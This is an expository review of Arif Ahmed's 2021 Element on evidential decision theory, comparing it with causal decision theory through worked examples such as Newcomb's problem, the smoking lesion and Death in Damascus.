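# Arif Ahmed's Evidential Decision Theory (2021)

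## What the book sets out to do and how it values a choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you do not know what will result from your choice. Most versions rank options by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates that average so that an option is exactly as good as the news that you will take it. Its main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), a family of rules that rank options by what they are likely to cause, leaving out anything they merely indicate. EDT and CDT usually give the same ranking, because an act is usually good news only when it has good effects. Their rankings differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

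Arif Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) explains and defends the evidential view in 66 pages, with another 31 of appendices. Cambridge University Press published it online on 24 September 2021 in the series Elements in Decision Theory and Philosophy, edited by Martin Peterson of Texas A&M University. Ahmed calls the book "this Element". He was then a philosopher at Cambridge. He has since moved to the Office for Students, the regulator of higher education in England, and was its director of free speech and academic freedom in November 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working* (2026). Before the Element, he had attacked the causal view at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He warns in that book's preface that it could not serve as a stand-alone introduction to decision theory, whereas the Element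 starts from the beginning.

The book opens with a short introduction, followed by 20 pages on news value, the quantity that EDT maximises. Each of the next three sections covers one kind of unorthodox advice. "Self-Signalling" is about options that signal good news but do nothing to cause it, "Randomization" is about options that scramble their own signals of bad news, and "Harmony" is about EDT evaluating future options in the same way as present ones. (Ahmed's plan of the book numbers these sections 2 to 4, but the contents page numbers them 3 to 5.) The book ends with a conclusion and three appendices, "Non-binary News Value", "Randomization and Accuracy" and "Bolker–Jeffrey Representation Theorem". The last appendix is longer than any of the three sections on unorthodox advice.

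Ahmed finds EDT defensible in all three cases and argues briefly for it in each. But he says on page 7 that his main aim in these sections is less to convince the reader than "to make vivid what it means". The book's abstract describes a more ambitious aim, which is to argue that evidential thinking makes for better decisions. Page 7 describes the three sections more accurately, so a critic who complains that they don't settle the dispute is asking for something Ahmed didn't set out to do there.

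### A bet on a horse

The Element is about normative decision theory, which concerns what people should choose given what they think and want. Descriptive decision theory predicts what they will choose. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg described situations in which people apparently make choices that do not maximise the expectation of anything. Such choices count against the prediction that people maximise expected value, but if they are irrational, they do not undermine the norm that people should maximise it. Ahmed notes that calling the choices irrational was a popular reaction to Allais's findings.

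A normative theory of the kind Ahmed has in mind needs two inputs, subjective probability and subjective value. Subjective probability, or credence, is how confident a person is that something is true. Subjective value is how much the person wants it to be true. In his example, a bettor must put $1 on one of two racehorses, Red Cadeaux or Dunaden. A win on Dunaden pays 25 cents and has a value of +10 to the bettor. A win on Red Cadeaux pays 10 cents and has a value of +8. Losing the dollar has a value of zero. The bettor is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will.

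| | Red Cadeaux wins | Dunaden wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Red Cadeaux | +8, 75% | 0, 25% | 6 |
| Bet on Dunaden | 0, 75% | +10, 25% | 2.5 |

The last column is the sum of each value in the row multiplied by its probability: 8 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 6 for Red Cadeaux, and 0 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for Dunaden. So the bettor should back Red Cadeaux. Maximax, which considers only the best possible outcome, favours Dunaden. Maximin, which considers only the worst, ranks the bets equally because the worst outcome of each is zero. Ahmed finds something like expected value more appealing, partly because it follows from plausible assumptions and partly because it gives the correct answer where the right decision is obvious.

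Each percentage in the table is the bettor's confidence in an outcome *if he takes that option*. In a horse race, the percentages are the same in both rows because a one-dollar bet neither helps a horse nor reveals anything about it. EDT and CDT disagree over how to interpret the "if" when the act does reveal something.

### Worlds, propositions and news value

Ahmed uses possible worlds to represent what a person is uncertain about. A possible world is a way things might be that specifies the whole of history. He draws the set of worlds as a rectangle in which each point is a world and one point is the actual world. A proposition is a set of worlds, and therefore a region of the rectangle. The proposition that it rains in Tokyo on New Year's Day 2020 is the region containing all the worlds where it does, and it is true if the actual world lies inside. "Or" merges two regions, "and" takes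 their overlap, and "not" takes everything outside a region. A partition divides the rectangle so that every world falls into exactly one region. If one of 40 starters must have won the 2019 Grand National, then "Tiger Roll won it", "Magic of Light won it" and 38 similar propositions form a partition.

Credence works like area. No proposition has a credence below zero, the whole rectangle has an area of 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The conditional probability P(S|A) is the share of region A that also lies in S, or P(S and A) divided by P(A). It measures how confident you would be of S if you learned A and nothing else.

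Ahmed's one-line statement of EDT is "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." News value puts a number on the wanting. Take an act A and a partition of states S, fine enough that A together with any one of them settles everything you care about. Then

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) u(A and S)

where u(A and S) is how good it would be for A and S both to be true, and the sum runs over all the states. In words: suppose you have just learned that you will do A. Work out how likely each state now looks, and average the values of the results with those probabilities as weights.

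A case from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the probabilities must be conditional on the act. A student reasons that she should not study for her exam because, whether she passes or fails, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. Her values are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without study. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The news value of studying is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. Her argument wrongly treated the chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies.

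The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called the quantity desirability. It applies to propositions of all kinds, so rain tomorrow has a news value, and so does a stranger's winning the lottery. In Jeffrey's theory, acts differ from other propositions only in that the agent can make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* says that the agent therefore seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, which it considers arguably a weakness, though perhaps one without consequence. Ahmed treats this perspective as closer to the purpose of the theory. He holds that a person's decision-making is as open to influence from the rest of the world as digestion is, and that only EDT fully accommodates this.

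### Where the numbers come from

People don't consciously assign numbers like +8 to outcomes, so a theorist needs some justification for using them. The usual justification is a representation theorem, which starts from conditions on a person's preferences that mention neither beliefs nor desires. One condition is transitivity, which requires that someone who would choose apples over pears and pears over bananas would also choose apples over bananas. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves as if they had certain credences and values and used them to maximise expected value. Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind. In papers of 1966 and 1967, the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the one that fits Jeffrey's theory.

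As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Bolker's theorem requires preferences over propositions to be transitive, complete and continuous, and every proposition to be divisible into finer ones. Two further conditions give the theorem its character. Averaging requires that if p and q cannot both be true, then "p or q" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. News value has this property, because for such propositions

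V(p or q) = [P(p)V(p) + P(q)V(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)]

which always lies between V(p) and V(q). The other condition, Impartiality, is a way of getting at probability through preference. Suppose you would be equally pleased to learn p or to learn q, and you join each of them with some better proposition r that excludes both. If p is less probable than q, "p or r" is the better news, because there is less of p to dilute r. Indifference between "p or r" and "q or r" is thus a test of whether p and q are equally probable, and Impartiality requires the test to give the same verdict for every suitable r. Jeffrey did not pretend that this was obvious. "The axiom is there because we need it", he wrote.

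Ahmed keeps all this out of the main text, which concerns EDT as advice to someone who already knows what they think and want. He puts the theorem in an appendix because he regards such results as contributions to the philosophy of mind. They identify the patterns of behaviour that would make it useful to credit a creature with particular beliefs and desires. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein. We say that a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow, because nothing in the dog's behaviour is complex enough to call for the distinction. For anyone with behaviourist sympathies, a representation theorem is even an account of what it takes to have a mind.

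Ahmed has a reservation, however, because Bolker's theorem does not determine a single set of credences. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. W. V. Quine had argued similarly that different assignments of reference fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, so there is no fact about which is correct. Ahmed doubts that the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem supports the parallel conclusion about credences, because it is "dubious just how behaviouristic" its axioms are, a question he discusses in the appendix.

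The axioms give one reason for such a doubt, whatever weight Ahmed himself gives it. He defines a behaviouristic preference for A over B as a disposition to choose A when B is the alternative. Bolker's preferences range over every proposition to which the agent gives some probability, including that it rains in Tokyo, or that either it rains there or someone sets a sprint record. No one ever chooses among propositions like these. A preference between them looks much more like a state of mind than a pattern of behaviour. If so, the theorem has assumed some of the psychology that it was supposed to derive.

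### The causal rule

David Lewis gave the causal rule its most compact form in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states it as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A and K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a maximally specific proposition about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now.

The student's case fits this form too. If studying never makes anyone fail, she has three hypotheses: that she would pass either way, that she would pass only if she studied, and that she would fail either way. Credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 reproduce her 90% and 20% chances of passing. Studying then has a value of 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.7 + (−2) × 0.1 = −0.6, the same as their news values.

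They match because of the assumption that her decision is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. If she instead believed that the students who study are mostly able ones who would pass anyway, her own decision to study would be a sign that she is able. That would raise the news value of studying, but Lewis's formula does not include this effect.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, isolate the difference by writing both rules in a single form. (They are critics of EDT, but the comparison is neutral.) News value comes out the same whichever partition you use, so long as u(A and K) is itself an average over anything that A and K leave open. Lewis's hypotheses can therefore serve as the states. EDT then weights u(A and K) by P(K|A), CDT weights it by P(K), and nothing else differs. Subtract one from the other and you have

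V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K|A) − P(K)] u(A and K)

The bracketed term is zero whenever the act gives no evidence about K. When it is not zero, the two rules assign the act different values, so they may rank the options differently.

In favor of weighting by P(K|A), Isaacs and Levinstein point out that if you want to know how well off you would be after doing A, you only want to consider worlds where you do A, and P(K|A) is how likely K is among those. The causal theorist replies that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one, and that one event can be evidence for another without causing it. For example, if you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, you should become more confident that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss does not cause the second to land that way.

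Lewis's version of CDT is one of several. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S|A) with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print and separated V, which they described as a measure of news value, from U, a measure of efficacy. Conditionals cause trouble when the act is itself a gamble, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if you had tossed it. Lewis's formula avoids this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the various versions make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

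### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the rules conflict is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. You know that a reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. You also know that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that you would take both.

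| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate, and let value be proportional to money. If you learn that you will take one box, you should be 99% confident that it is full. If you learn that you will take both, you should be 99% confident that it is empty. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

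V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and EDT favours one box by a wide margin.

CDT uses two dependency hypotheses here: that the opaque box is full whatever you do, and that it is empty whatever you do. If q is your credence in the first, the causal value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × q. The causal value of taking both is $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more. Because q cancels, this holds however confident you are that the million is there, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't enter the comparison.

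Two-boxing does better in each column of the table, as not studying did for the student, and Schwarz observes that each camp accuses the other of something like her mistake. Reasoning column by column is safe only if the columns are independent of the choice. Causal theorists take this to mean causal independence, which holds because the boxes' contents are fixed, while evidential theorists take it to mean probabilistic independence, which does not hold. These readings rest on the familiar arguments that one-boxers nearly always leave richer and that two-boxers always get $1,000 more than they would have got from the opaque box alone.

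The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing has a news value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has a news value of $1,001,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 × p, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. The two values are equal when p is 0.5005, and EDT recommends one-boxing at any higher accuracy. At an accuracy of 50%, EDT recommends two-boxing because of the extra $1,000.

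The accuracy in this sum must hold for each choice separately. Suppose a predictor guesses "both boxes" every time, in a population where 99% of people take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time but always leaves the opaque box empty. Taking one box would then be no evidence of a million dollars, and EDT would agree with CDT that you should take both. News value depends on how much your choice changes your confidence that the opaque box is full. Because a million dollars is at stake against a thousand, a difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough for EDT to favor taking one box.

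## Choices that signal good news without causing it

Someone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem doesn't cause the million dollars to be there, but her choice is evidence that it is, and according to EDT that is reason enough to make it. Ahmed devotes pages 27 to 38 of the Element to self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly for what it reveals about yourself or your situation. Calvinists who believe in predestination may face the same kind of choice in real life. On their view, God has already decided who is saved, so an upright life can't earn salvation, but it may be a sign of it.

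Ahmed's bibliography includes several works on self-signalling by psychologists and economists. Bodner and Prelec distinguish the utility of an act's consequences from "diagnostic utility", the pleasure or pain of learning something from having chosen it. Quattrone and Tversky, in a chapter on self-deception and voting, had people hold a hand in ice water before and after exercise. In between, they told some that people with a healthier type of heart tolerate the pain better after exercise, and told others the opposite. The first group then kept their hands in longer, though enduring cold water can't change anyone's type of heart. Voting raises the same issue, since your own vote hardly affects the result but may be a sign that many like-minded people will vote. In his 2014 book, Ahmed argues briefly that EDT can justify voting in a national election on similar grounds.

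But diagnostic utility differs from news value. The pleasure of believing that your heart is healthy is an effect of keeping your hand in the water, so CDT can count it too. News value depends on how likely your heart is to actually be healthy, given what you do. EDT would therefore favour an act that is a good sign even if you would never enjoy the news.

### The argument for taking both boxes

The simplest argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every possible state of the world. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Evidentialists accept this but deny that it settles the matter, because the opaque box is much more likely to be full if you take it alone.

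Causal theorists defend taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque one. Whatever she sees, she will want you to take both. Since you already know what she would advise, they argue, you should do it. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection*, finds this persuasive and states the principle behind it. If you would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B before you know the answer. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, so its defenders have to explain what is wrong with the principle.

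Ahmed's 2014 book offers a counterexample. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve his chance of survival, so he should obviously buy it. But suppose a time-traveller first tells him whether he will survive. If he is going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if he is going to live, he doesn't need it. So he should buy the drink once he has been told, whatever the answer, even though he should buy the armour if he hasn't been told.

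Schwarz disputes the first half of this. A soldier who learns that he will die and then decides against armour should think it quite likely that armour would have stopped the blow that kills him, so he can hardly be content with his decision. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about the boxes. If so, the example gives a two-boxer no new reason to abandon the principle.

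### Why ain'cha rich?

The main argument on the other side is that one-boxers end up with more money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes a recent version from a 2012 paper by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
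4. Therefore CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

David Lewis had already given the standard reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". A typical one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a typical two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000. Either of them gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so the two-boxer makes the better choice despite having worse options.

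Ahmed grants in the 2014 book that two-boxing is best given the situation the agent is actually in, but says that this "looks beside the point". Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks it is exactly the point. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, and nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich. He also describes a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the argument from riches favours CDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you are going to win, it is better news that you backed the Red Sox, since you get $2 instead of $1. If you are going to lose, it is again better news that you backed the Red Sox, since you lose $1 instead of $2. So EDT always backs the Red Sox and loses an average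 of 70 cents a bet, while CDT backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. (Ian Wells and Weatherson have built further cases in which EDT foreseeably does worse.)

Ahmed answers that "foreseeably" must mean foreseeable on the evidence the agent has when choosing. A bettor who knows that she will win can foresee a larger prize from the Red Sox. Schwarz accepts that this deals with the example, but points out that ranking options by their expected payoff on the agent's evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is EDT, so the argument now assumes its conclusion. Schwarz prefers to compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among them two-boxers always do better. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify that comparison without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, and says the same of Ahmed's comparison. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales likewise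 concludes that the argument does not resolve the dispute. That seems right, because the two sides agree on the averages but disagree about which people count as having faced the same choice.

### The smoking lesion

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, so critics of EDT have looked for a case where people agree. The best known is the smoking lesion. Susan believes that smokers often get lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer. Ahmed thinks she clearly should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees.

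The case causes trouble for EDT because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares show in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that you can turn one into the other by renaming the parts. Under a simple application of EDT, Susan should therefore abstain for the same reason that she should take one box.

Ahmed's response in 2014 is the tickle defence. The lesion most likely makes people smoke by giving them a desire to, and Susan can tell whether she has this desire. If she does, she should already think that she probably has the lesion, and if she doesn't, she should already think that she probably doesn't have it. Either way, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking, since she enjoys it.

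Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that half of people have the desire. The lesion is present in 80% of those who have the desire and 10% of those who don't, and 90% of the first group smoke, compared with 10% of the second. Suppose also that the lesion affects smoking only through the desire. A thousand people then divide up like this:

| | Smoke, lesion | Smoke, no lesion | Abstain, lesion | Abstain, no lesion |
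|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| No desire | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Of the 500 smokers, 365 have the lesion, which is 73%. Of the 500 abstainers, 85 have it, which is 17%. Let the lesion always lead to cancer, with a value of −100, and let smoking be worth +1. If Susan knows nothing about her own desire, the news values are

V(smoke) = −100 × 0.73 + 1 = −72

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.17 = −17

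and EDT tells her to abstain. Now suppose she notices that she has the desire. In the first row of the table, 360 of the 450 smokers have the lesion, and so do 40 of the 50 abstainers. Both proportions are 80%, so

V(smoke) = −100 × 0.8 + 1 = −79

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.8 = −80

and EDT tells her to smoke. The bad news came with the desire.

With the same numbers, abstainers do far better on average than smokers, so evidentialists need the defence if they want to use the argument from riches. In Neal's version of the taunt, a non-smoker could ask a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" An evidentialist who wants Susan to smoke must reply that the relevant comparison is among people with the same evidence as hers, where smokers do slightly better.

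### What if Susan doesn't know her own desires?

The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that Susan knows what she desires. Bas van Fraassen challenged the first assumption by suggesting a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan's real options would then be to try to smoke or not to try. Trying to smoke would not be a sign of the lesion, even if smoking might be, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz agrees in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, but he is more worried about the second assumption.

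Ahmed suggests, citing Paul Horwich, that people who did not know their own credences and values could not apply a decision rule. Schwarz replies that a rule like EDT only requires you to choose the act that is best by your actual beliefs and desires, which you can do without knowing what they are. He adds that, on Ahmed's own account, a theorist derives a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences using Bolker's theorem. Bolker's axioms do not require that person to know those beliefs and desires.

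Ahmed also argues that Susan would discover her desire by deliberating. If she finds herself deciding to smoke, she learns that she wants to, and smoking then gives her no further evidence of the desire. Schwarz objects that if she is certain she will smoke, the discovery comes too late, because she has already decided. The news value of abstaining is also undefined, since she gives abstaining a probability of zero. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news.

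Suppose Susan takes the smoking rates in the table to apply to her. According to EDT, she should then smoke only if she is more than about 99.8% sure that she has the desire. If she is 99% sure and abstains, her confidence in the desire falls to about 92%, and her confidence in the lesion to about 74%. If she smokes, her confidence in the lesion is just under 80%. That difference of almost six percentage points outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so she should still abstain according to EDT. The 99.8% threshold depends on the invented values, but whenever the disease is terrible and the pleasure small, a little doubt about one's own desires is enough for the problem to return.

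Ahmed has another argument for cases where desires are not fully known. Suppose EDT tells Susan to abstain, and she knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Abstaining would then show her only that she avoids bad news, which has no bearing on whether she has the lesion. So neither abstaining nor smoking is evidence about the lesion, and smoking is not worse news after all, which contradicts the assumption.

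The doubtful step is the claim that avoiding bad news has no bearing on the lesion. It does if people with the lesion would smoke regardless, as in Schwarz's revised case. You believe that a gene causes cancer and also, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire. You are not a carrier, but you don't know that. You would mildly enjoy smoking, but avoiding cancer matters far more to you. Since all carriers smoke, abstaining would be excellent evidence that you are not one. Under EDT you should abstain, and under CDT you should smoke. Ahmed's contradiction doesn't arise, because you can't tell whether smoking is worse news for you without knowing whether you are a carrier.

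Schwarz is "not fully convinced" that the case is coherent, and it does require remarkable ignorance. You would have to be unable to tell whether you would accept cancer in exchange for a cigarette, and few people are that mistaken about themselves. But the calculation above suggests that EDT's critics need much less ignorance than that, since ordinary uncertainty about the source or strength of a desire may be enough.

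### The metatickle and Newcomb's problem

Ellery Eells extended the tickle defence to every problem in which a common cause produces both an act and the thing the act indicates. Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that the original tickle was an imaginary sensation in the little finger that you feel only if the opaque box is full. You can't count on having such a sensation, but Eells thought that you always have access to a "metatickle", a proposition T that describes all your relevant beliefs and desires.

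Let C be the common cause and A the act. Eells holds that C can influence a choice only through beliefs and desires, because these are what determine a rational person's choice. Once you take T into account, C makes no difference to the probability of the act:

P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C)

If you are certain of T, the act and the cause are independent for you. Independence runs both ways, so learning that you will do A tells you nothing about C. And since the act was evidence about the state of the world, S, only by being evidence about C, it tells you nothing about S either:

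P(S|A and T) = P(S|T)

In the smoking case, this is the tickle defence again. In Newcomb's problem, it means you are equally confident that the box is full whichever option you take. The news values then match CDT's values, with two-boxing worth exactly $1,000 more, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT. But Ahmed defends one-boxing, so he needs self-knowledge to cancel the signal in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem. His 2014 book offers a basis for this distinction. He says there that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly sets them apart from others who face it. They all want money and believe the same things about the boxes, yet the predictor can still tell what each will do. Knowing that you want money therefore doesn't help you guess what the predictor did.

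If people with the same beliefs and desires choose differently, though, the obvious explanation is that they use different decision rules. Eells ruled this out, arguing that a common cause can change what a rational person believes and wants, but not their decision rule. Neal replies that this argument works only if everyone is perfectly rational, in which case they would all make the same choice and the predictor would need no skill. Careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be wrong about decision theory, whichever side is right.

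Later work has tried to reach Eells's conclusion without assuming that people know their own minds from the start. Simon Huttegger used a model by Brian Skyrms in which each move towards an option gives the agent evidence to take into account before moving again. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's evidentialist ends up taking both boxes. Khan shows that the agreement with CDT does not extend as easily to problems where each option looks worse once you lean towards it. In those problems, the outcome can depend on how the tickle operates during deliberation.

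### A lesion that acts through the decision rule

Ahmed, too, dismissed the idea that the smoking lesion might work by changing people's decision rules. He argued, in a passage Neal quotes, that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who don't know that smoking is a sign of it. For them EDT and CDT lead to the same choice, so preferring one rule to the other couldn't be why they smoke.

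Neal accepts this for the case Ahmed has in mind, but describes another in which everyone once believed, mistakenly, that smoking was a sign of cancer without causing it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Only some of them smoked. Researchers later discovered that the correlation was real and smoking did not cause it, and they found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule such as CDT. Neal admits that this story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one.

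Here no desire gives Susan the news in advance, so EDT tells her to abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He asks whether you would try to avoid cancer by doing something you considered irrational if you noticed that people who seem rational to you get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. He allows that an evidentialist might abstain, but asks why the intuition in favour of smoking should then count in the ordinary case and not in this one.

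An evidentialist can answer that Susan's evidence differs between the two cases. In the ordinary case she can already infer from her desire what she would learn from smoking, whereas in Neal's case she has no such evidence. This makes the two verdicts consistent, but it doesn't explain why it seems so obvious that she should smoke in the ordinary case. Few people who say she should smoke ask how well she knows her own desires. Neal seems right to suspect that they are thinking causally and that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards.

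He also notices that Ahmed elsewhere allows the possibility that Ahmed calls absurd here. Ahmed argues that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people must each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do, a common cause could affect how people deliberate and so defeat the tickle defence. Ahmed accepts only versions of this dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems.

Finally, Neal supposes that Susan could pay a small fee to find out whether she has the lesion, and that the knowledge is worth nothing in itself. Under CDT, she should save her money, since she should smoke whatever the answer. EDT seems to require her to pay and then smoke whatever the answer, which Neal finds clearly irrational. But EDT has this implication only if paying is a good enough sign that she doesn't have the lesion. Suppose the figures of 73% and 17% now describe the effect of the lesion on people's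 decision rules. If those who pay are mostly evidentialists, and only 17% of them have the lesion, then paying half a unit and smoking has a news value of −17 + 1 − 0.5 = −16.5, slightly better than −17 for abstaining. If 45% of those who pay have the lesion, as in the whole population, the value is −44.5, and under EDT she should abstain without taking the test.

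## Randomised choices and future choices

An evidentialist avoids acts that are signs of something bad, even when the acts themselves are harmless. Sometimes every act open to her is a bad sign, but she can still choose in a way that reveals nothing, for example by tossing a coin. The second kind of unorthodox advice in the Element is to take such options, which Ahmed says "scramble their own signals of bad news".

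CDT gives you little reason to pay for a coin toss. If you toss a coin to decide between two options, the toss is worth the average of the two, and an average can't be higher than the better of them. Yet people and animals often do behave randomly. Thomas Icard asks in *Why Be Random?* (2021), which the Element cites, whether this is only a rule of thumb or has some deeper justification that the usual theory misses. One of the seemingly arbitrary decisions on the Element's first page may be an example. The Naskapi of Labrador chose where to hunt by the cracks and spots that appeared on caribou bones held over a fire. Omar Khayyam Moore, in a 1957 paper that Ahmed also cites, suggested that such methods stop hunters from falling into patterns that their prey could learn. (The Element's appendix on randomisation and accuracy presumably concerns the accuracy of beliefs, since the bibliography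 lists works on randomised experiments and on scoring forecasts.)

A causal theorist can approve of the Naskapi's method, because random hunting gives the caribou no pattern to learn. EDT and CDT disagree when the prediction has already been made and randomising can no longer affect it.

### Dicing with Death

Ahmed described such a case in a 2014 article, "Dicing with Death", adapting a story that Gibbard and Harper had used in 1978. Death tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow, in either Aleppo or Damascus. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would be, and he can't change it now. If you are in the other city, you will live a long life. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where you go. Death may have predicted whether you would accept, but he can't predict how the coin will land.

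Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee 1, and suppose that Death is right 90% of the time about people who pick a city themselves. The news values are

V(Aleppo) = V(Damascus) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

V(coin) = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

so you should pay for the coin under EDT, and it would be worth paying any fee below 4.

For CDT, let q be your credence that Death is in Damascus. Then

U(Aleppo) = 10q

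U(Damascus) = 10(1 − q)

U(coin) = 5 − 1 = 4

The coin's value doesn't depend on q, because a fair coin has an even chance of sending you away from Death wherever he is. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. So under CDT the coin is never the best option, however small the fee. Ahmed thinks paying for it is obviously rational and concludes that CDT is false.

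It is harder to say which city CDT favours. In Newcomb's problem, you could ignore your credence about the opaque box because it cancelled out. Here your credence about where Death is matters, and it changes as you make up your mind. If you lean towards Aleppo, you should suspect that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better, but leaning towards Damascus then makes Aleppo look better. Causal theorists often apply Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, which ends when nothing favours a further shift. Lu (2018) shows in *On Dicing with Death* that this process can settle only where you give each city a probability of one half and the coin a probability of zero. According to James Joyce, you may then pick either city for no reason. William Harper thinks you will have reasoned yourself into being a chance device. If he is right, you don't need to buy a coin toss, since you can randomise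 for free.

### What can Death predict?

Lu mainly objects that Ahmed never explains how Death can predict your choice but not the coin. Lu considers two explanations. The first is that Death fits statistical models to your past behaviour. But you have never had an appointment with Death before, so he has no relevant data. If you had survived several such appointments, you would have no reason to think that he predicts well. The second is that Death simulates your deliberation, starting from your beliefs and desires. If you are a causal theorist, the simulation would end where your deliberation does, evenly split between the two cities. Lu argues that since you can't tell which city you will then pick, Death can't tell either, even from a perfect simulation of your deliberation.

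The last step seems too quick. Something in your brain breaks the tie, and Death might know about it even if you don't. Ahmed's argument doesn't need an extraordinary predictor, either. If Death's accuracy is p and the fee is f, the coin has the higher news value whenever

5 − f > 10(1 − p)

With a fee of 0.1, any accuracy above 51% is enough. A predictor can do slightly better than chance because people are bad at being random. The Element cites a 2014 experiment on rock-paper-scissors by Wang, Xu and Zhou, who found that players' moves depended on the result of the previous round.

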